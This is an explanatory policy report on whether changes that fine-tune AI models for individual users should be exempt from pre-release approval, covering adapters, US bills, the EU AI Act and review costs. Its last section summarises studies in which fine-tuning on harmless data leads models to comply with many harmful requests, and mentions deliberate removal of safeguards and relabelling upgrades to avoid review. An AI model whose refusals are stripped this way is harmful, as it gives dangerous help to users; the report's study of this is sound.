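# Regulatory exemptions for individualised modification of AI models

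## How models are reviewed before release and how they are changed for one user

AI models usually change after their first release. Companies retrain them on a customer's documents, give them standing instructions, or connect them to a memory of earlier conversations. An individualised modification is a change to a model's weights, instructions or stored context for one user or customer. The simplest kind is a saved note about how a person likes their emails written.

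Several bills before the US Congress would give such changes legal significance that they mostly lack today. The bills would establish pre-release approval, under which a model may not reach users until an authority has reviewed it and permitted its release. Somebody would then have to decide whether a model retrained for a single user is a new model that needs its own review or falls under an exemption. An exemption is a provision that frees a defined class of modifications from pre-release approval or from a duty attached to new models. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires such approval for general-purpose models.

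### Weights and training compute

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called model weights, that determine its outputs. The computer splits text into tokens (word fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word), then multiplies and adds using the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token in real text. The training program measures how much probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and much else.

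Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train or modify a model. For models of the usual design, a rule of thumb comes close enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each training token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to adjust that weight takes about four more operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights (also called parameters) and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

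### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of data or graded tasks. SB 1047, a Californian bill on advanced models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined it more loosely as "adjusting the model weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

To fine-tune a model on examples, a customer supplies pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as a request for a condolence letter and the letter the user actually wrote. The training program then applies the original training procedure to these outputs, adjusting the weights until the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones.

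In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies problems and a grader instead of sample answers. The grader may be a short program that checks a number or a second model that scores answers against a rubric. In a common version of the method, the model makes a batch of attempts at each problem and the grader scores them. Training then makes attempts that scored above the batch average more likely and the rest less likely. If two of eight attempts score 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so training weights each success by +0.75 and each failure by −0.25. The method suits tasks where a right answer is easier to check than to write, and it can strengthen ways of solving a problem that do not appear in the customer's files. The SB 1047 definition fits this method awkwardly, because the model itself generates most of the text used to adjust it.

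Either kind of fine-tuning can change all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights for one purpose or user. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. A model's weights are stored in large grids, or matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix W with d rows and k columns and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where the rank r is a small number such as 16. When the model runs, it uses W + BA in place of W. The adapter needs only r × (d + k) new numbers. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in the original matrix.

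Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with seven large matrices in each. A rank-16 adapter on all of these matrices has about 207 million weights, or 0.3% of the base model. One that covers only two matrices per layer has about 33 million, or 0.05%. At two bytes per weight, the base takes up 140 gigabytes and the larger adapter about 0.4. A provider (the company or person legally answerable for a model placed on the market) can therefore keep one copy of the base in its machines and load a different adapter for each user, which makes a separately trained model per person affordable. These percentages describe storage and are a poor guide to how much an adapter changes behaviour, because the product BA enters the computation for every token, at every layer the adapter covers.

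Customers can fine-tune a model in two ways. They can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify, and train it on hardware they own or rent. Or they can upload data to a provider's service and use the changed model without holding its weights. During 2025 OpenAI sold fine-tuning on examples and by reinforcement for some of its models, Google sold tuning of Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform, and Amazon sold it through Bedrock, its service for renting models. In October 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, opened a service called Tinker that trains adapters on open-weight models. Providers change which models customers can fine-tune with every generation, and have often excluded their strongest model. A regulator who wants to know whether customers can fine-tune a particular frontier model will need to check the provider's current documentation, and check it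 again a few months later.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Much personalisation involves no training. A provider or customer can write instructions that the software places before every conversation. With document retrieval, a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Memory works in much the same way, but the passages come from notes the system saved during earlier sessions. None of these methods changes the model's weights, and deleting the added text restores the earlier behaviour.

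These changes are clearly distinct from fine-tuning in law, but they can have similar effects in practice. A model with fifty of a user's old letters in its input may imitate that user's style about as well as a model with an adapter trained on those letters. A law that defines modification only as a change to weights would treat the two models differently even if nobody could tell apart the letters they produced.

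Models that keep learning in use have no finished version for a reviewer to examine, because their weights continue to change after release. A provider could create much the same situation with ordinary tools by retraining each user's adapter every night. Approval rules that refer to "a model" and "its release" assume one fixed object and one date, which these systems lack.

### Three invented cases

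Three cases, all invented, serve to test any proposed exemption.

In the letters adapter example, a provider trains an adapter on one user's letters so that the model drafts correspondence in that person's style. The base model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The letters total 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, which is as much as a diligent correspondent writes in a lifetime. That is one token for every 7.5 million in the base model's training data. The adapter runs on the provider's own machines, behind the provider's safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving harmful help).

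The clinic model starts from the same base, this time as an open-weight model. A clinic downloads it and trains all 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens of patient notes, for use by its staff. That makes the clinic a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who changes a model. Because the clinic holds the weights, the model has only the filters and monitoring that the clinic sets up. The clinic is also one customer with many users, so calling its model "individual" stretches the term slightly.

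The laboratory model is a frontier model that a biology company fine-tunes through the provider's service, using reinforcement learning on 5,000 graded research problems. The company doesn't know how much compute went into the base model, so it cannot calculate what share its modification adds. The number of problems is also a poor guide to the amount of training. With 16 attempts at each problem and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes 800 million tokens in a single pass through the set, eight times the volume of the clinic's notes. Of the three modifications, only this one is meant to make a very capable model better at something that might worry a reviewer.

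### Approval, notification and disclosure

People use "review" loosely for several different duties. Under an approval rule, the developer must wait for permission. Under a notification rule, the developer must tell an authority that a model exists or is coming, and may then go ahead. Under a disclosure rule, the developer must publish documents or hand them over, but no official has to read them before release.

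Most of the American law in force requires disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-model laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would also have required transparency reports for new or substantially modified frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. China's filing rules for public AI services are closer to requiring approval.

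A power to block falls between notification and approval. The developer may release the model unless the authority objects, and how far this differs from approval depends on how often the authority objects and how long it may take. The drafter of an exemption can waive one of these duties and keep another. For example, a provider might not have to wait before releasing a user's adapter but still have to tell the regulator each quarter how many adapters it trained.

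### The voluntary review in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under Section 3, several agencies must build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that description. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public release can come later still.

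All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework, and a White House official confirmed in August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Public knowledge of its contents comes from people who attended or heard about a meeting with AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that day, in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, that the framework asks for pre-release testing only of closed American models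 with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that open-weight models from US companies are exempt. His sources expected disputes about which models count as "state-of-the-art". The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open-weight models are also exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also describe an exemption for open models. The reports agree on the main point, but they may well draw on the same few people, and outsiders cannot check the framework's wording.

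Large AI companies may find the voluntary review hard to refuse. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request, and on 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch it broadly. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, treats this episode as government approval in practice. Executives also told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. But this evidence concerns a handful of very large companies with much to lose from a dispute with Washington, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to a clinic.

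The administration argues against going further on the grounds that regulation is too slow. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through its process, the Straits Times reported. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Cairncross's objection has some force for individual modifications, since a user's adapter could be out of date before a 30-day review ended. But a rule that exempted these modifications could avoid that delay just as well as having no rule at all.

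The order doesn't mention fine-tuning, so how it applies to the three cases has to be inferred. The letters adapter gives a model no new hacking skill, and nothing in the order suggests that anyone would ask to see it. The clinic model has an open-weight base, which the framework reportedly exempts. This exemption matters because, if nobody reviews the base, there is no reviewed version to compare with the thousands of modifications that follow. The laboratory model is harder to classify because its base may well be a covered frontier model that the government has already tested, and the order doesn't specify whether a customer's version counts as another model under development. Even if it does count, the order's tests measure cyber capability, and this modification is meant to improve the model's ability in biology.

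### Bills that would require approval or allow a block

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The federal government later turned against most AI regulation, but Congress began seriously considering licensing again in 2026.

The plainest approval rule is in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a full licensing regime under which an advanced model needs approval before release. An older Senate bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). The American AI Security Act would require NSA review before first release and again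 after substantial modifications, MeriTalk reports. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal approval for high-risk systems as part of a charter for AI companies, but her proposal is a framework and not an introduced bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

Other proposals would let the government block a release without requiring a permit for every one. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. They report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding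 federal safety standards, also includes a power to block models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a similar power in September, with a right of challenge in federal court, though no text was public at the time. Amodei's outline of 30 November also includes a power to block models, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026).

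The AI Kill Switch Act would apply after release. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The revenue threshold would exclude any model with a single customer, unless the law counts the customised version and its base as one system.

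The FRONTIER Act has the most material on fine-tuning. Its July 2026 text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan), counts spending on fine-tuning and modification as AI development spending. The accompanying *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, "counting the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification". The 70-billion-parameter base model used for the letters adapter and the clinic model has 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. The biology company cannot make this calculation for its own base model. Trahan has since reworked the bill, and by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, she had published a new summary but no new text.

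The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. It would ban superintelligent systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, does not mention fine-tuning, but it defines superintelligence to include a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks. On a natural reading, a base model could be banned because of capabilities that later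 fine-tuning might bring out, even if nobody had fine-tuned it yet. Regulators would then have to consider possible modifications when judging the base model. An exemption for individual users would make little difference for the most capable models, because the base models themselves would be illegal. The term "easily" would need a definition, which the summary does not give.

It is unclear whether any of these bills will pass. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but Republicans still hold the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

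### Duties and market access in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) does not require general-purpose models to be approved before release. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply.

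Under the Commission's guidelines, the treatment of a modified model depends on how much compute the modification used. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses. Once these rules apply, such a system must go through a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The provider usually carries out the assessment itself, but software that counts as a medical device may need a certificate from an outside body. The clinic model could come under these rules if staff used it to help decide on treatment, but probably would not if it only tidied up notes. The same would be true if the clinic had bought the model ready-made, because the rules depend on how the system is used.

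### Whether any text exempts changes for individual users

None of these laws or bills is known to expressly exempt modification for individual users. Executive Order 14409, which is short enough to check line by line, contains no such exemption, and neither does the sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Press accounts of the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft mention none, but a journalist summarising a long bill in a few paragraphs would have little reason to mention one. Before concluding that the bills contain no exemption, a drafter should search the text of each for "fine-tun" and "modif" and read its definition of "model".

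Several of the texts use the term "substantial modification" for a change that a law treats as large enough to trigger new duties, though the definition differs from law to law. The term appears in the FRONTIER Act summary and in accounts of the American AI Security Act and the Great American AI Act draft. Where a duty applies only to substantial modifications, smaller ones are implicitly excluded, very likely including the letters adapter. Because that exclusion depends on the size of the change, it would also cover an equally small modification that a provider shipped to ten million people, but it would not cover the biology company's modification if a regulator judged it substantial.

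## Deciding whether individual modifications need an exemption

An exemption is only useful if the approval rule would otherwise cover changes made for individual users. A rule limited to substantial modifications may not need one. But a bill might define "model" so broadly that every new set of weights counts as one, or leave "substantial" for a regulator to define later. A cautious provider would then have to treat each user's adapter as a possible new model, and might well stop offering adapters.

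### How many modified models there are

No one has counted individual modifications, and outsiders cannot see most of them. The best public figures come from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models, where uploaders can record the parent model that theirs came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models and found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. That figure is a minimum because it omits fine-tuned models whose uploaders recorded no parent.

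Counts of "derivatives" are higher, partly because they include copies that nobody has retrained. One IBM model in the same dataset had 146 descendants over five generations, but only five of its 18 direct descendants were fine-tuned. The other 13 were quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower precision to save memory.

More recent counts concentrate on Qwen, the family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged with the name. Hugging Face's August report put the number at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 the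 same month. A law that applied to "every modified model" would be open to the same disagreement about what to count.

The public listings also miss the cases that matter most here. The letters adapter stays on the provider's machines and the clinic model in the clinic, so neither would appear on Hugging Face. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives a rough idea of commercial activity. It notes that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023, though many of them may never have modified anything.

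About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so many modifications are probably abandoned experiments, but others are heavily used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models fine-tuned on examples and another 16% to models that continued their original style of training on new text. A regulator who ignored modified models would miss much of what people run.

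### What it would cost to review each one

Suppose a provider trains letter-writing adapters for one million users, and an official spends one hour reviewing each. At 1,800 working hours a year, the reviews would take about 556 staff-years. An hour is barely enough to read a test report, and spending a 40-hour week on each adapter would take about 22,000 staff-years. If the provider retrained every adapter nightly, even one-hour reviews would require about 203,000 full-time officials.

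This is a strong argument against review by hand, but software could do much of the reviewing. If the provider put 1,000 standard test questions to each adapter, and each question and answer came to 500 tokens, testing a million adapters would take 500 billion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so with the 70-billion-parameter base the tests would take about 7 × 10²² operations, roughly 1% of the compute that trained the base. Grading the answers would add to this, and a standard set of questions finds only the problems its writers thought of. Officials could also look at the adapters with odd scores and at a random sample of the rest. Spending an hour on each of 10,000 adapters would take less than six staff-years. The number of modifications therefore rules out individual approval by officials, but not automated tests or spot checks.

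Review costs burden small firms most because much of the cost is fixed. If a review costs a hypothetical $100,000, a provider with ten million users pays one cent per user, while a clinic with 40 staff pays $2,500 per employee. Williams and colleagues expect such costs to drive some modifiers out of the market, and others to ignore the rule because they think enforcement is unlikely. If evasion were widespread, a regulator could know less about modified models than it would under a light registration rule.

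However, a small firm can make a dangerous modification. The biology company might have a dozen employees, and Williams and colleagues don't consider a firm's size a good proxy for risk. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025), an analysis of EU law, proposes simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms but would keep them liable. This addresses the complaint about cost more directly than exempting small firms would, and a clinic whose model harmed someone would still be liable.

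### Privacy

A reviewer who wanted to understand the letters adapter would naturally ask for the letters. ICLE's *The Trust Constraint on Personalized AI*, an issue brief that argues for light regulation, counts compelled disclosure to courts or regulators among the most serious harms from personalised AI. It argues that people expect confidentiality from these systems, much as they do from a doctor or lawyer, and will withhold the information that makes personalisation useful if they cannot rely on it. Asking for patient notes would also raise a legal problem, because the clinic owes its patients confidentiality. The biology company would worry about disclosing trade secrets.

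A reviewer can test a model without seeing its training data. The provider could run the tests itself and send the regulator only the scores. If officials prompted the model directly, some training data could still leak, because fine-tuned models sometimes repeat passages from it. A test transcript could, for example, contain a sentence from a real letter.

An exemption would also protect the letters only from being seen by the government, since the provider already has them. Williams and colleagues concede that making providers police modifications may encourage surveillance, such as storing chat logs for long periods. If a drafter exempted adapters to protect privacy but then required close monitoring of their use, users could have less privacy than after a single review.

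### What users gain, and the limits on their choices

The argument from autonomy is that people should be able to shape a tool they write and think with, and that a user who wants blunter letters shouldn't need a government's permission. ICLE adds the safety argument that a model with information about its user can better distinguish a professional's question from a malicious one, and so can refuse less often without helping malicious users. This is plausible for a nurse asking about lethal doses, but the brief includes no measurements of the effect, and a malicious user can supply a false history.

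How much users would lose by waiting for approval is hard to estimate. ICLE cites a finding from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use generative AI. That figure covers generative AI in general, so it doesn't show what individual fine-tuning adds. Users might get most of that benefit from saved notes and sample letters, which a rule limited to changes to a model's weights would not delay.

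Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale describe the benefits and dangers of personalised models in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024). They note that developers usually train models on feedback pooled from many people, although people legitimately disagree about tone, conversational norms and values. A personalised model could be more efficient for its user, give the user more autonomy and serve groups that the default model serves badly. It could also encourage over-reliance, collect intimate data, sort people into crude profiles and deepen polarisation across society.

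The policy proposal has three tiers. National or international law sets restrictions that nobody may lift, such as a ban on producing illegal material. The provider may add its own restrictions and requirements for a particular product. Users may adapt the model as they like within these limits.

The proposal suggests a reasonable basis for an exemption, although it concerns what a personalised model may do rather than when an authority must review it. The law could exempt the user's choices from prior review because the outer limits would still apply. Whether they would is an empirical question, since fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken trained refusals. The provider's filters would still apply to the letters adapter, but the provider of the clinic's base model has no practical way to enforce its restrictions after the download.

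Many of the harms that Kirk and her co-authors list would also be hard to find before release. Over-reliance, for example, develops over months of use, so an official testing a new adapter for an afternoon would not see it. Someone mainly worried about these harms has little reason to oppose an exemption from pre-release approval and good reason to want checks after release.

### When the reviewed model is no longer the one in use

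The most serious objection to an exemption is that a review of one model gives no direct evidence about another. Reviewers test a particular set of weights with particular safeguards, and fine-tuning produces a different model from the one they tested.

The small size of a change is weak evidence that it is safe, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards, and can add capability at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. This weakens the argument supporters of an exemption can make that most changes, like the letters adapter, are small.

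A better reply is that reviewers can test modified copies of the base model before approving it. They could fine-tune some copies on typical user data and others on deliberately harmful data, and see how the copies behave. The approval would then be based partly on evidence about the versions that customers are likely to make.

That only works if somebody reviews the base model. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, Qwen's share of new fine-tuned models and other adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026. With adaptations this concentrated, a thorough review of a few base models would cover most public modifications. But the voluntary American framework reportedly exempts Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, so an American regulator would have no review of its own for the most popular base model.

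Repeated modification weakens the connection further. Laufer and colleagues found some models nearly 40 generations from their original base, though many families span far fewer generations. If an exemption allowed each modification to improve a measured capability by 5% over its parent, 40 modifications could raise that capability to seven times the original (1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 7.04) without any of them breaking the limit. The sensible fix is to measure every change from the last reviewed version.

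Regulators could not count on modifiers to pass down the history needed for this. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card, the document describing what the model is and how to use it, is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derivatives have cards with phrases that suggest software wrote the card. Licences also tend to become more permissive as models are successively modified, sometimes in ways that depart from the parent's terms. If modifiers neglect a licence that the original developer could enforce in court, they would probably be no more careful about keeping a voluntary record of changes for regulators.

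### Many small risks

A risk that is negligible for one user may not be negligible across a million users. Suppose each of a million adapters has a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a serious incident. If those chances are independent, the expected number of incidents is one a year, and the probability of at least one is about 63%.

Individual review would do little about this, because an official with an hour for each adapter could not recognise a one-in-a-million danger. The unmodified base model would also carry some risk across a million users, and only the extra risk from the adapters counts against an exemption. Much of that extra risk probably comes from things the adapters share, such as the training software and the provider's filters. A fault in one of these could affect every adapter, a possibility overlooked if we assume that adapters fail independently. A single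 review of the shared procedure could find such a fault.

Some risk would still depend on the user. For example, someone could impersonate another person by training an adapter on that person's letters. A test of dangerous capabilities would not detect this problem, but a check on who wrote the letters might.

### General upgrades sold as customisation

An exemption would also give providers a reason to relabel their products. For example, a provider that had made its model much better at programming and did not want to wait for approval could put the improvement into every customer's adapter, mix in a little of each customer's own data, and describe the result as a million individual modifications.

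The drafter can deal with most of this by requiring that an exempt change come from the user's own data or instructions, and by counting any component that goes to many users as one modification. A regulator could check compliance fairly easily. For example, if adapters trained on the letters of a thousand unrelated people have all improved at programming by about the same amount, the improvement did not come from the letters.

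Williams and colleagues describe a related trick, in which a developer barred from training on certain data creates a subsidiary to do it. They suggest placing responsibility on whoever has economic control over the development, whichever legal entity does the work.

### The argument for starting with original developers

Williams and colleagues consider who should have legal duties when one company modifies another's model, which is a broader question than whether to grant an exemption. They want governments to issue voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers. Where the law regulates original developers, they think it should also require them to deal with the risks of modification. They would place duties on modifiers later, if evidence shows that those duties are needed.

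They favour this order partly for practical reasons. Original developers are generally well resourced, and many say they already monitor customers, limit fine-tuning or allow a safety margin in their capability assessments. There are at least thousands of modifiers, ranging from individuals to multinationals, so regulating them would greatly enlarge the regime. Many modifiers also know too little about the model they are changing. A company that fine-tunes through a provider's service may not notice that it has weakened the model's refusals, and may be unable to repair them.

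Under the proposal, the original developer would have to identify modifications likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, and add safeguards where feasible. It might vet customers, watch for fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons, and tell customers which changes would take the model outside the range the developer had tested.

Williams and colleagues ask policymakers to monitor incidents involving these models closely and to investigate whether someone had modified the model. If modified models caused enough harm despite the guidance and the developers' duties, targeted duties on modifiers would be easier to justify. Even then, policymakers would ideally regulate a modifier only if its changes had created an unacceptable risk, or were sufficiently likely to, and if regulating it as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk.

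Under one proposed approach, the law would apply to a modifier only if it already covered the original model. The modifier would also need to have knowingly and significantly altered the safeguards, or to have another reason to believe that the change might create unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer or a large gain on tasks used in high-risk domains. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that new safeguards dealt with it.

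If the regime began at 10²⁶ operations, the clinic would have no such duties, because its base model is too small. The biology company probably would have them if its training made a regulated model significantly better at hazardous biology. The scheme doesn't cover the letters adapter, because the provider is modifying its own model and is already responsible for it.

Williams and colleagues concede that verifiable examples of modifiers causing harm are "surprisingly scarce", possibly because harm is hard to trace to a modification and news reports rarely discuss the underlying model. They think modified image generators plausibly produced some of the deepfakes in the news, but they don't know. They also accept that duties on original developers could leave a regulator unable to act directly against a reckless modifier, and could push developers to forbid useful changes. Many of those duties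 would be impractical for open-weight models, and customers of closed ones may find ways around the controls.

The scarcity of examples is a problem for the evidence test. If investigators can't tell whether a model was modified, harm from modified models will go unrecorded however common it is. The test works only if providers and modifiers keep records from the start, so an exemption that waived record-keeping along with approval would eliminate much of the evidence about whether the exemption was working. Waiting for harm is also a poor approach to rare catastrophes, because the first recorded case could be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent.

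Their paper assumes that governments will regulate original developers, though not necessarily by requiring approval. They briefly consider approval when comparing AI with medicines. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer can make minor changes to a licensed drug by notifying the regulator, but major changes need approval. They suggest that if AI models needed approval before release, major modifications might need it again. This comparison supports exempting the letters adapter, but gives no reason to exempt the laboratory model merely because it has one customer.

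### Questions to answer before granting an exemption

A drafter should take these questions roughly in order, since the answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Would the approval rule cover the modification in the first place? If not, a clarifying sentence in the definition of "model" may be enough.
2. Has anyone reviewed the base model, and did they test fine-tuned copies of it? Without such a review, an exemption for the clinic model would have nothing to rest on.
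3. Which duty causes the trouble? If it is the wait for permission, the law can let providers release letters adapters immediately and still require automated tests.
4. What could this kind of change do to the model's safeguards and dangerous capabilities, and has anyone measured it? For the laboratory model, the answer may decide the matter by itself.
5. Who could stop the model after release? A provider can switch off an adapter on its own machines, but only the clinic can withdraw the clinic model.
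6. Does the change come from the user's own material, or will the same component reach many other people?
7. What records will providers and modifiers keep, and what kind or number of incidents would lead the regulator to narrow or withdraw the exemption?

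## Testing what fine-tuning does to safeguards and behaviour

A tester can check how fine-tuning has changed a model's refusals and general behaviour by giving it the same prompts before and after and comparing the answers. Software can easily do this for every adapter, but interpreting the results correctly is harder.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of models' safeguards before and after fine-tuning. The researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibited, and put them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share with the worst grade. They then trained each model for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly,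 two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and repeated the test. After training on Alpaca, the share of worst-grade answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. After training on Dolly, the shares were slightly lower, at 23.9% and 12.1%.

Those models are out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes training Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on only 100 harmless examples. The standard Llama 3 model then complied with 75.4% of harmful requests. Two further versions went from complying with none of the requests to complying with 85.7% and 59.6%. These effects are much larger than the 2023 ones and took far less data. The training settings probably explain part of the difference, since Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened refusals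 more. The 100 examples did much less harm to two useful skills the researchers also measured, so a customer who only checked that the model still did its job might not notice the weakened safeguards.

The letters adapter is therefore large enough to matter. If a letter averages 400 tokens, the user's 2 million tokens amount to 5,000 letters, or fifty times as many examples.

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training only on helpful answers may push it towards complying with everything. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that helps to separate the effect of the training data's content from the effect of the training process. They had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained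 the model on those answers instead of the originals. It complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than before training, and far less often than after training on the original answers. The loss of safety seems to come mainly from training on text that differs from what the model would have written itself.

This is a concern for the letters adapter, because a personal style differs by definition from the model's own. None of these experiments used one person's correspondence, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a provider should expect some loss of refusals until it has tested the adapter.

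Screening the training data is unlikely to prevent the problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples can pass a toxicity filter because they contain nothing for it to detect. Controls elsewhere in a provider's service may do better. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer harmful requests than before. The training log showed a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI was adding protections during training or when the model answered. They could not tell which, or how the training alone would have affected the model. The letters adapter would have this kind of protection, unlike the clinic model.

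People can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards deliberately, and a test that relies on the modifier's honesty will not catch them.

### Making the comparison fair

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 5.5% in the Alpaca experiment and 4.5% in the Dolly one. The model was the same, but each dataset came with its own standing instructions. A tester has to use the same instructions before and after the modification, as well as the same grader, limit on answer length and temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token.

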